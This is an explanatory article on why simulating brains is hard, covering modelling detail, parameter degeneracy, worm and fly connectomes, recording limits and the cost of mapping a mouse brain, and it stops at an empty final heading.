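# Obstacles to simulating brains: limited understanding, computing cost and ethics

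## What a neural simulation is and what it needs

A neural simulation is a computer model that reproduces the activity of nerve cells, or neurons. Some simulations cover a handful of cells. The largest have as many neurons as a human brain, though each model neuron is far simpler than a real one. Neuroscientists use these models to test ideas about how nervous systems work, and some hope one day to run a faithful copy of an entire brain, a goal usually called whole brain emulation.

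Three obstacles slow brain simulation. Neuroscientists do not know which details of a brain a model must include, and they cannot yet measure many of those likely to matter. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* describes more than 25 years of attempts, with little success, to simulate even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Large, detailed models are also expensive to run, mainly because it is hard to store and move so much data. Finally, a simulation close enough to a human brain might have interests of its own, in which case experimenting on it could wrong it.

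### Neurons and their signals

A neuron takes in signals from other cells, combines them and passes a signal on. Most neurons have a tree of fine branches, the dendrites, which collect input, and one long fibre, the axon, which carries output. Protein pores in the cell's outer membrane, called ion channels, open and close to let charged atoms through, which changes the voltage across the membrane. When enough input pushes the voltage past a threshold, many channels open at once and the neuron produces a spike, an electrical pulse about a millisecond long that travels down the axon.

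The axon usually meets the next neuron at a synapse, where the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter into a narrow gap. The neurotransmitter makes the receiving cell either more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and many grow stronger or weaker with use. Neuroscientists call this change plasticity and regard it as a basis of learning. Some neurons also pass current to each other directly, through channels called gap junctions. Not all neurons spike, and most of the worm's neurons seem to signal with smoothly varying voltages instead, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025).

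A connectome is a map of the synapses between neurons, and it leaves out much of the brain's chemistry. In neuromodulation, neurons release substances such as dopamine or neuropeptides (short protein fragments) that can spread beyond a single synapse and change how a whole circuit behaves. In the worm C. elegans, neuropeptides act over seconds to hours, and the genome encodes more than 300 of them, about as many as the worm has neurons. Electron microscopes, which supplied the images for nearly all existing connectomes, detect very little of this chemical signaling.

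Zanichelli and colleagues later put out a website edition of their survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, and the figures below come from it.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), adult | about 300 | 0.002 (whole body) |
| Zebrafish larva, 5–7 days old | about 100,000 | 0.08 |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | 0.04 |
| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | 420–460 |
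| Human, adult | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million |

The mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as the fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as the mouse. Neuron counts understate the jump from insects to mammals, because a model also has to represent the synapses. The same edition reports about 50 million synapses in the whole fly brain and about 500 million in one cubic millimetre of mouse brain.

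### How much detail to include

A modeller has to decide how much of this biology to keep. The simplest model that still produces spikes is the point neuron, which has no shape and needs only one or a few equations. One number represents the cell's voltage. Incoming spikes push the voltage up or down, and between them it drifts back towards its resting value. When it crosses a threshold, the model neuron fires and the voltage resets.

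A real neuron's shape affects what it does. A signal that arrives at the tip of a long dendrite reaches the cell body later and weaker than one that arrives close to the cell body. A multi-compartment model captures this by splitting the neuron into connected segments, each with its own voltage and mix of ion channels. More detailed models also track the concentrations of chemicals inside each segment, and the most detailed would follow individual molecules.

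*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), still the standard starting point for the subject, arranges these options into eleven levels of increasing detail. Level 1 consists of large functional modules of the kind that early AI researchers wrote by hand. Networks of spiking neurons come at level 4, ion channels and compartments at level 5, concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules at level 6, single molecules at level 10 and quantum effects at level 11. The computing power a model needs rises quickly towards the molecular end, while the understanding it needs falls. This is because physicists know a lot about how molecules move, whereas the functions of a whole brain area are probably very complicated and nobody fully understands them.

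An informal poll of the invited experts at the workshop put the level needed to simulate a whole brain between 4 and 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might do, and two suggested that parts of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. The poll doesn't settle much, and seventeen years later Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as unresolved.

How much detail a brain simulation needs depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which a system has when its large-scale behaviour does not depend on its small-scale details. An accurate model of a laser can describe how its beam builds up and dies away without following each atom. A turbulent fluid lacks this separation, so a model that skips the small eddies gets the large ones wrong. Nobody has shown which case the brain resembles. Sandberg and Bostrom report that stimulating a single neuron can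 influence an animal's decision about what it senses, which is worrying because it shows that small disturbances sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if there is no separation at any workable level.

Sandberg and Bostrom also argue that researchers could copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. In their view, copying requires a complete inventory of the parts and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. The large-scale behaviour should then follow, even if no one can explain it. They add that researchers still need theory to know which data matter, and some grasp of the high-level behaviour to tell whether the copy works. Limited understanding of the brain can therefore mean either lacking a theory of thought or lacking measurements of synapses and ion channels, and the missing measurements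 are the more direct problem for an emulation.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine can run another's software by imitating the other machine's low-level operations. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

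They also give a stricter version, which treats a brain as a state with two rules. One rule turns the present state and the incoming signals into the next state, and the other turns the state into output. A second system simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, the states of the two systems can be paired one to one so that both follow the same rule for moving from state to state.

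Taken literally, this definition probably excludes brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the copy and the original grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, which a model meets if its errors are smaller than the brain's own random noise. The copy would then do something the original might equally well have done.

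Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a large language model trained on somebody's diary. The model learns the writer's style and opinions and can produce convincing new entries. But a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have written the same pages. Ask the model about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions and it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain, they say, would find the stored memory or report that there isn't one. (This is a little generous to emulation. People misremember their childhoods all the time, and a faithful copy would misremember in the same way.)

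Researchers use the word "simulation" inconsistently. Maximilian Schons, who led the survey, told the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators because they reproduce some human behaviour by other means. But in *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons writes that they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. Neuroscientists also use "simulation" loosely for any computer model of neural activity, including emulations, and "neural simulation" has that broad sense.

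### The survey and its minimum standard

The 175-page State of Brain Emulation report is the first review of the field on this scale since Sandberg and Bostrom's. It covers the five animals in the table above. Its main finding is that a shortage of experimental data holds the field back more than hardware or algorithms do. It does not address ethics or consciousness.

The survey's authors have a stake in the field. Two of them, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov, have built prominent models of the fly brain and the mouse cortex, and Shiu holds equity in the brain-emulation company Eon Systems. The short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, openly appeals to funders. The authors also disclose that they used language models to draft some of the text and extract data from papers, and say that they checked the results. These are reasons to be more cautious about the survey's optimism,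 but they don't make it wrong about what experiments have measured.

The survey sets a floor for calling something an emulation at all, which it names a "minimal brain emulation". On the website edition's wording, Zanichelli and colleagues require that a model

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- take its wiring from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
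- use point neurons or something more detailed;
- run on the timescale of spikes.

This list includes neither plasticity nor neuromodulation, so a model could pass without being able to learn. A model could also pass without being accurate, for example if it had the right wiring but gave every synapse the wrong strength. The paper edition states that faithfulness is a separate matter, which researchers have to establish by comparing a model's predictions with measurements from the animal.

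Schons gives a stricter list in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, his introduction for newcomers. He says a "biologically faithful" emulation needs multi-compartment neurons, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, cells other than neurons, and a virtual body for the brain to control. He says no existing model is fully accurate in this sense.

The two editions of the survey define "whole brain" differently. The paper, dated September 2025, sets the minimum at 90 per cent of an animal's neurons, while the website sets it at 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume. Schons's guide says that the fly model Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 has over 127,000 neurons, about 91 per cent of a 140,000-neuron brain, which meets the paper's threshold but not the website's. His essay says the same model has all 140,000. The editions also give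 different estimates for a mouse brain. The paper estimates that images of a complete mouse brain would fill about 1 exabyte, or a billion gigabytes, and the website estimates half that. The website's estimate of the computing power needed to run a mouse brain is 50 to 100 times the paper's.

### Why people want brain simulations

Much of the interest is in basic science. With an accurate model, an experimenter could read out every neuron, change one synapse, and rerun the same moment to see what difference it made, whereas in a living animal they can record only some neurons and disturb a few. Sandberg and Bostrom called such a model an ideal test bed for neuroscience. Even a good model of a fly would help to show how a nervous system steers flight on very little energy, so a model would not have to be human to be useful.

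The second reason to simulate brains is medical. The Allen Institute expects that virtual experiments could help researchers understand Alzheimer's disease, ALS and addiction, and could screen new drugs for safety and effectiveness. Schons is more cautious in his guide, comparing brain models to the software engineers use to design aircraft, which has not replaced the wind tunnel. He thinks a model could help researchers choose which neurons or brain areas a treatment should target, but that physical drug trials would continue.

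A related hope is that simulations would spare animals. Schons writes that researchers could run at least some experiments digitally before trying them on a living subject, which might reduce the number of animal experiments. But in the near term, better simulations probably require more animal work, because building and checking a model takes recordings from living animals, and then brains removed and cut into thin slices.

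The last reason is that some people hope AI systems built on the brain's architecture would be easier to align, meaning easier to make act in accordance with human values. Schons says this was his main motive when he started, but that he is now less sure, given how fast AI is developing. Others think the research could backfire. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that a finished human emulation would be aligned "in a sense", but concludes that research towards one is likely to do humanity more harm than good.

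## Small circuits that are mapped but not fully understood

Limited understanding is a problem even in nervous systems small enough for neuroscientists to identify every cell. Researchers have spent decades studying the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of lobsters and crabs. They know, at least in outline, which cells connect to which in both, but they still can't fully predict what either circuit will do.

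### The lobster's stomach rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, a pattern in which three groups of neurons fire in turn and which repeats about every second and a half. A pacemaker group of three electrically coupled cells fires first and inhibits the others. When it falls silent, a single neuron called LP rebounds from the inhibition and fires, and then a group of five to eight neurons called PY does the same. The pattern is so regular that an experimenter can easily tell when it has gone wrong, which makes the ganglion useful for studying how a circuit's output depends on its parts.

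Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied how precisely those parts have to be set. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons, one for each group, joined by seven synapses. Each model neuron was a point neuron with eight kinds of ion current. They chose five or six versions of each neuron and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero up to a strength that almost fixes the receiving cell's voltage for as long as the input lasts. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

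About 20 per cent of the circuits fired their bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared the circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the real rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, and kept only the circuits that came within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on all 15. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of all the circuits.

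The circuits that passed had very different internal settings. In one pair with almost identical output, every synapse and ion channel setting that the paper plots differs by a factor of three or more. Six of the seven synapses could take any strength in the tested range, but the synapse from LP to PY was nearly always weak in the circuits that passed. It is also weak in real lobsters, which slightly supports the model. Requiring a closer match did not narrow the settings much. When the researchers picked one circuit with a medium-speed rhythm, they found 633 that matched it to within 10 per cent on every feature, and most of the synapses in that set still varied over the whole range.

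This is an example of parameter degeneracy, in which many different settings give nearly the same activity. It seems to extend beyond the 2004 model. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a newer set of pyloric circuits with simpler model neurons. All of them fire in the same order with similar timing, yet 7 of their 15 parameters range over more than 94 per cent of the values allowed.

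A simulation can show that many settings would work, but not that real lobsters differ this much. Prinz and colleagues point to measurements showing that the density of a given ion channel in the same identified neuron varies severalfold between animals. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues critically examine the claim in light of their own experiments and models. The dispute matters less for building a simulation than it might seem, because even if every lobster had the same settings, researchers could not work them out from the rhythm alone.

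### Why matching normal activity is not enough

A made-up example with two parameters shows the difficulty. Suppose a neuron's firing rate, in spikes per second, is 10 + 2*E* − *I*, where *E* and *I* are the strengths of its excitatory and inhibitory inputs. If a recording shows the neuron firing at 20 spikes per second, any pair of values with *I* = 2*E* − 10 fits it exactly, including the two in this table.

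| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation (*E*) | 10 | 30 |
| Inhibition (*I*) | 10 | 50 |
| Normal firing rate | 20 | 20 |
| Rate after a drug halves inhibition | 25 | 45 |
| Rate after warming raises *E* by half and doubles *I* | 20 | 0 |

Models A and B are indistinguishable under normal conditions, but the drug makes B fire almost twice as fast as A, and warming silences B while leaving A unchanged. A modeller who chose B because it fitted the recording would not have known about these differences.

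The example also suggests a remedy. If the experimenter gives the real neuron the drug and it fires at 25 spikes per second, only model A fits, because the response to the drug gives a second equation for the two unknowns. Recording for longer under normal conditions would not have distinguished the models.

Lobsters and crabs don't regulate their body temperature, and their ion channels speed up by different amounts as they warm. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* therefore adds temperature sensitivity to the pyloric model to study how the bursts keep their relative timing. Chemicals called neuromodulators can also switch the real ganglion between many patterns. Prinz and colleagues suggest that fewer of their model circuits would qualify if each also had to work properly under neuromodulation.

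Some parameters also matter more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* varied the settings of 100 models that started with different settings but similar output, and found that the rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels. This is a problem for building models from connectomes, because electron microscopes show synapses but very little about ion channels.

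### What the worm's wiring leaves out

White and colleagues published the first map of the worm's nervous system in 1986, after about 15 years of work. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles. The map was a composite of several animals. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, it had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, and earlier attempts to assemble the whole diagram had assumed without good reason that a few traced neurons could represent others.

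Researchers have since mapped the brains of about ten individual worms. The same neurons tend to touch in every worm, but as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Nobody yet knows how much these differences matter for a simulation.

A wiring diagram also does not show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another, or how strongly. To measure these effects directly, Randi, Sharma and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They stimulated neurons in the head one at a time, for up to half a second, and watched how the others responded over the next 30 seconds. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

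In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. The true share is probably higher, because the statistical test was strict and many pairs passed neither the test for having an influence nor the one for having none. Directly connected neurons were more likely to influence each other, but a large fraction of such pairs reliably showed no influence.

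A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so comparing these results with the wiring means accounting for indirect routes as well as direct synapses. Randi and colleagues built a model that adds up all the routes. They took the connection strengths from the connectome, estimated from gene expression which connections excite and which inhibit, and used standard assumptions about timing. The pairs of neurons with large predicted responses did tend to have larger measured ones, but the fit across all pairs was very poor. They measured it with *R*², which is 1 for a perfect prediction. The model's *R*² was below 0, which means its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time.

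The model may have had the right connections but the wrong strengths. To check, the researchers kept the wiring fixed and chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements. The fit improved but was still poor. They then looked for signals that don't travel through the wiring.

The main candidates were neuropeptides and other chemicals that neurons release from packets called dense-core vesicles. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for this kind of release. In the mutants, one neuron influenced the other in a smaller proportion of pairs, and activity matched the wiring somewhat better, though still not well.

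The clearest case was the neuron RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections. When the researchers stimulated it in normal worms, three types of neuron (URX, ADL and AWB) responded strongly, although the wiring model predicted no response. In the mutants the responses were weaker or absent. All three carry receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells take two or three steps and depend on tiny synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

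A wider search found 53 pairs in which the first neuron reliably influenced the second in normal worms and reliably did not in the mutants. These pairs may communicate entirely outside synapses. Some responses arrived in less than a second, so it no longer looks safe to leave neuropeptides out of a model covering a few seconds, at least for the worm. Leaving them out would have been reasonable before, because modellers generally thought of neuropeptides as slow background influences that change how readily a circuit responds.

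The worms engineered for the atlas were unhealthy. They crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second when free, against 0.15 for ordinary worms, and the researchers held them still during the recordings. The wiring model could also have failed partly because its assumptions about timing were wrong. But the RID result does not depend on that model, nor does the finding that many directly connected pairs of neurons show no measurable influence. It is less clear how far the RID result applies to larger animals. Chemicals drift easily across a worm's head, but Randi and colleagues accept that the size of mammalian brains might limit the speed and reach of chemical signals.

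Randi and colleagues also recorded unstimulated worms to see which neurons tended to be active together. A model built from the measured influences predicted these patterns better than the wiring model did, and raw synapse counts did worst. Other researchers are mapping the chemical links. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines data on anatomy, gene expression and which peptides bind to which receptors into a draft map of neuropeptide signalling. The mapped network is dense, but it shows only which cells could signal to which, not how strongly they do.

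### Models of the whole worm

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, is the best-known attempt to combine such data into a working simulated animal. It connects a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body and can produce basic crawling. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two large gaps. Researchers have made direct electrical recordings of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to use values from related channels in other species. In the version they describe, signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm cannot sense its own movements.

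In BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, simulated neurons drive a worm's body and receive feedback from what the body senses. The model has 136 multi-compartment neurons with 14 types of ion channel, and a soft body with 96 muscles that moves through simulated fluid. The virtual worm zigzags realistically towards an attractive chemical, and the body simulation runs in real time.

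BAAIWorm is an advance on OpenWorm, but it leaves out more than half of the worm's 300 or so neurons and covers only one kind of behaviour. The team checked model cells against electrical recordings from five neurons and modelled the other neurons by grouping them with functionally similar cells. BAAIWorm also leaves out neuropeptides. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, so does every other simulation of the worm.

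Parameter degeneracy is a worry here too. The BAAIWorm team tuned the model's synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, without holding each synapse to what biologists know about its neurotransmitter. The match, measured on correlations between pairs of neurons, has a mean squared error of 0.076. This is a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is decent but not close. Since the tuning aimed at realistic activity, the match is also weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The lobster results suggest that many other settings might have done as well, and the ones the team found might not respond as a worm does to a drug or an injury.

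Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on pooled recordings from 284 worms instead of modelling the biology. The networks predicted each worm's next moment of neural activity from the moments before. The best ones stayed accurate for 20 to 30 steps of about 0.7 seconds each, or about 20 seconds at most. They predict only neural activity and do not model the senses or behaviour.

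In one type of network, each doubling of the training data cut the prediction error by a factor of about 1.57. By this trend, predicting 180 steps (about two minutes) would take roughly 30 times as much data, or recordings from about 8,400 worms. Thirty times the data is nearly five doublings, which would reduce the error about ninefold, and 180 steps is nine times 20. The estimate therefore seems to assume that the length of a good prediction grows in proportion to its accuracy. This may be optimistic, because in a chaotic system each halving of the error extends the prediction by only a fixed amount of time.

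Even so, a determined programme could record 8,400 worms. One well-known set of recordings covers about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each, and recording 8,400 for that long would take some 2,200 hours. But that much data might be needed to predict just two minutes of activity in one of the simplest nervous systems known, and the resulting model would not explain how that system works.

### How much a wiring diagram settles

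Simeon and colleagues' networks learned from recordings and did not start from the connectome. A modeller who uses both should need fewer recordings, and Beiran and Litwin-Kumar have developed a theory of how many fewer. They imagine two artificial networks with the same wiring and synapse strengths but different cell properties, such as how easily each neuron becomes active. One network stands for the brain and the other for the model. They ask whether training the model on some of the brain's activity makes it reproduce the rest.

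*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises theoretical work which found that the wiring alone often leaves many different patterns of activity possible, so a modeller cannot predict what the brain will do from a connectome alone. That work also found that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can be enough to identify the right pattern.

Recordings from a few neurons can reveal a lot about the rest, partly because a connectome, or wiring diagram, removes most of the unknowns. Without one, a modeller would have to estimate the strength of all 90,000 possible connections in a network of 300 neurons. With one, only a few properties of each cell remain unknown, perhaps several hundred numbers in all. The neurons also affect one another, so a recording from one cell carries information about the unrecorded cells that drive it.

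This is encouraging for brains too large to record in full, but the theory assumes that the modeller has every connection at its correct strength. Randi and colleagues' results suggest that worm models are missing some connections and have the wrong strengths for others. If a model lacks a chemical signal that the animal uses, fitting it to recordings will compensate by giving the cells false properties. The model may then match the recordings but fail when conditions change.

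The obvious way to catch such errors is to disturb the circuit experimentally, as in the two-parameter example. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed doing this for the whole worm, by stimulating its neurons systematically until they had worked out how each one turns input into output. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments. Meanwhile, modellers can check their models against the existing atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulates the simulated neurons one by one and compares the resulting map with the one from real worms.

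### Testing neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried to find out whether neuroscientists' usual methods could explain how a nervous system works, given complete data on its wiring and activity. They applied those methods to a machine that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, which is the chip in the Apple I computer and is almost identical to the one in the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip's circuits, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

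The simulator lends some support to Sandberg and Bostrom's view that one can copy a system without understanding how it works as a whole. The team needed the wiring and the rule that a single transistor follows, but didn't have to know what the chip was computing. Worm modellers have much of the wiring but lack the rules for most of the cells.

Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and each game as a behaviour. They first disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, while disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Disabling any one of another 186 stopped exactly one game. These 186 transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that one game happened to depend on when the others did not. A careless researcher could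 wrongly conclude that some of them were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched on more often when the last pixel on the screen had a particular brightness, just as some neurons in the visual system respond to particular sights. Yet none of the five shown in the paper was directly involved in setting the brightness. Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another, found some real links between parts of the chip but missed an obvious one. A method for summarising the activity of all the transistors at once did identify the chip's clock and the signal that controls whether it reads or writes memory. That was a success, but it fell far short of the account an engineering student could give of how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

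An obvious objection is that chips are very different from brains. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel and have far more inputs than a transistor, and they evolved, whereas a small team of engineers designed the chip. Methods developed for brains might therefore fail on a chip but still work well on brains. The task also put the methods at a disadvantage, because a video game uses most of the chip at once, while experimenters usually try to find tasks that isolate one function.

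Jonas and Kording accept that one should be careful about generalising from chips to brains, but reply that most of the differences ought to make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor where a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, it does exactly the same thing every time, and the researchers could record or disable any part of it. They also doubt that any task uses only one function of a brain. Their reply is partly persuasive, because patterns that look meaningful in brain data can turn up in a system where they mean very little. Finding such a pattern in a brain therefore proves less than researchers tend to assume. The same methods could still be useful on brains, which may be organised in ways that suit them better.

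Brains are harder to study than the chip in at least one way, because they keep working when their circuits change or suffer damage, whereas nearly half of the chip's transistors are indispensable to every game. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses a finding by Kispersky and colleagues that the mechanisms behind this resilience cause Granger causality to fail when researchers use it to infer a circuit's connections from its activity.

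## How much of a brain can be recorded and mapped

Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of the chip they studied and could record the activity of every transistor in it. Neuroscientists have nothing comparable for any brain. They can record activity only while an animal is alive, and so far only from some of its neurons. To map the synapses, they have to remove the brain and cut it up.

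### Recording a living brain

Functional MRI covers the whole human brain from outside the skull, but it is too slow and too coarse to pick out single neurons. Researchers have to put electrodes into the brain or look at it through a microscope to do that.

An electrode probe is a thin needle with hundreds or thousands of recording sites along it. Each site picks up voltage changes from nearby cells and can time a spike to the millisecond. But a probe records only the neurons close to its path, usually no more than about 1,000 at once, and it damages the tissue it passes through. It can also be hard to tell which neuron produced which signal.

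Calcium imaging covers far more cells. Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes, so researchers engineer animals whose neurons make a protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises, and then film the tissue. But calcium levels change much more slowly than voltage, and the microscopes often take only 1 to 30 images a second, so spikes that come close together blur into one.

In voltage imaging, the glowing protein responds to the voltage itself, which lets researchers see single spikes in many cells at once. Zanichelli and colleagues report recent recordings from tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish at close to the speed of spikes. The technique is still being developed, and the recordings are short.

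Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm. In mice the record is about one million neurons in the cortex, or 1.4 per cent of the brain's total. These recordings last minutes to hours, and researchers usually have to hold the animal's head still.

Recording of the worm, which has 300 neurons, lags behind recording of a fish with 100,000. Schons attributes this to the worm's movement. As it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into loops that no current software can track. Researchers have recorded less than a third of the neurons in freely moving worms.

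Schons also compares recording methods by how many measurements they collect per second. In the 1980s, electrodes could sample about five cells 200 times a second, for a total of 1,000 measurements per second. Optical methods can now sample a million cells about 20 times a second, for a total of 20 million. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements per second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. The best current recordings fall short by a factor of 700 for the mouse and 860,000 for the human.

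Zanichelli and colleagues argue that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain faces severe physical constraints and will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Most of a mammal's neurons lie too deep to image with a microscope, and electrodes can reach them only by damaging the tissue in the way. At 1,000 neurons per probe, covering a mouse brain would take 70,000 probes in a space of less than half a cubic centimetre, and covering a human brain would take 86 million. In people, researchers record single neurons only in clinical settings and only from tiny areas.

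Even a complete record of spikes would miss the chemical signals that turned out to matter in the worm. There are hundreds of these chemicals, and researchers have built glowing sensors for only a few.

### Turning a brain into a wiring diagram

Mapping a brain's wiring is easier than recording its activity in one important respect, because researchers can chemically preserve a dead brain and then take years to image it.

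Researchers first cut the preserved brain into slices, often tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). They photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and software aligns the photographs into a three-dimensional image made of blocks called voxels. To follow the thinnest branches, the voxels must be no more than a few tens of nanometres across, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024).

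Next, software traces each neuron through the image. It makes split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join parts of different neurons. Merge errors can be especially harmful to a simulation because they give one model neuron the connections of two. People then check the results and correct the errors, a step called proofreading.

The images take up a huge amount of storage. A cubic millimetre of brain contains a million billion voxels 10 nanometres across, which at one byte each fill a petabyte (a million gigabytes). A mouse brain of about 440 cubic millimetres would therefore need 440 petabytes, or 0.44 exabytes. This is close to the lower of Zanichelli and colleagues' two estimates, and two bytes per voxel would give roughly the higher one. Their estimates for a human brain range from 1 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes).

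Zanichelli and colleagues report methods that compress the images by up to 128 times. But the Allen Institute says the amount of data makes electron microscopy of a whole human brain impossible, though it considers it feasible for a whole mouse brain. For humans, it plans a coarser map that shows most of the large, insulated axons but not the synapses.

### The maps so far

The fruit fly is the only adult animal besides the worm with a complete and proofread connectome. In September 2026, a team led by the Janelia Research Campus published the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026), who worked on the map at Google, call it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons and the result of a ten-year partnership. A map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord is also available,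 so researchers can now begin to see how much the wiring differs between individual flies.

Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammal brains. The largest piece mapped in the mouse, by a project called MICrONS, is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons. Software found 523 million synapses in it. The team had also recorded activity from the same tissue while the mouse was alive, so modellers can compare what neurons did with how they were connected.

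Most of the MICrONS map is still uncorrected. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) report in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* that thoroughly tracing about 1,500 of its neurons took years and more than a million manual corrections. Those neurons are just over 1 per cent of the sample, and each needed roughly 670 corrections on average.

The human equivalent, a dataset called H01, covers about a cubic millimetre of the temporal cortex, at the side of the brain. That is less than a millionth of a human brain. When the team first released the dataset, they had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

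Small samples also cut off most long connections. Allen Institute researchers traced complete neurons from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the mouse brainstem that helps regulate attention. SciTechDaily's *Researchers Map the Brain’s Mysterious “Blue Place” and Discover a Record-Breaking Neuron* reports that their axons averaged about 35 centimetres in length and that one reached 70. It is unusual for neurons to reach so much of the brain, but many others also send axons well beyond a cubic millimetre. In a sample that size, a modeller often can't tell where an incoming axon started and has to invent the signals it carries.

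### What a mouse connectome would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. But mouse neurons are larger and more branched than those of a fly or a young fish. Schons says that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. He estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents.

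The usual reference point for mapping a whole mouse brain is *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British research charity. It recommends aiming for a complete map within 10 to 15 years. It identifies proofreading as the most expensive step, which might take about 100,000 person-years with 2023 technology.

Wellcome's online summary gives no price, but accounts of the report by Schons and Payne (2024) put proofreading at $7 billion to $21 billion. Payne's *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* adapts the report's figures and gives $300 million for imaging and $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons. Payne also takes from the report a separate figure of more than $1 billion for storing the raw images in the cloud.

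The proofreading estimate of 100,000 person-years may be too low for the methods it was based on. At 2,000 working hours a year, it allows about three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, far less than the 40 hours Schons mentions. At his figure of $1,000 per neuron, the total would be $70 billion, and Payne and colleagues conclude from the experience of MICrONS that tracing a whole mouse brain would cost tens of billions. The estimates may be based on different standards of accuracy, since correcting every small branch takes much longer than correcting the main ones.

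Schons argues that three recent advances could make it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. That is about $1.43 per neuron.

### Why the newer estimates are so much lower

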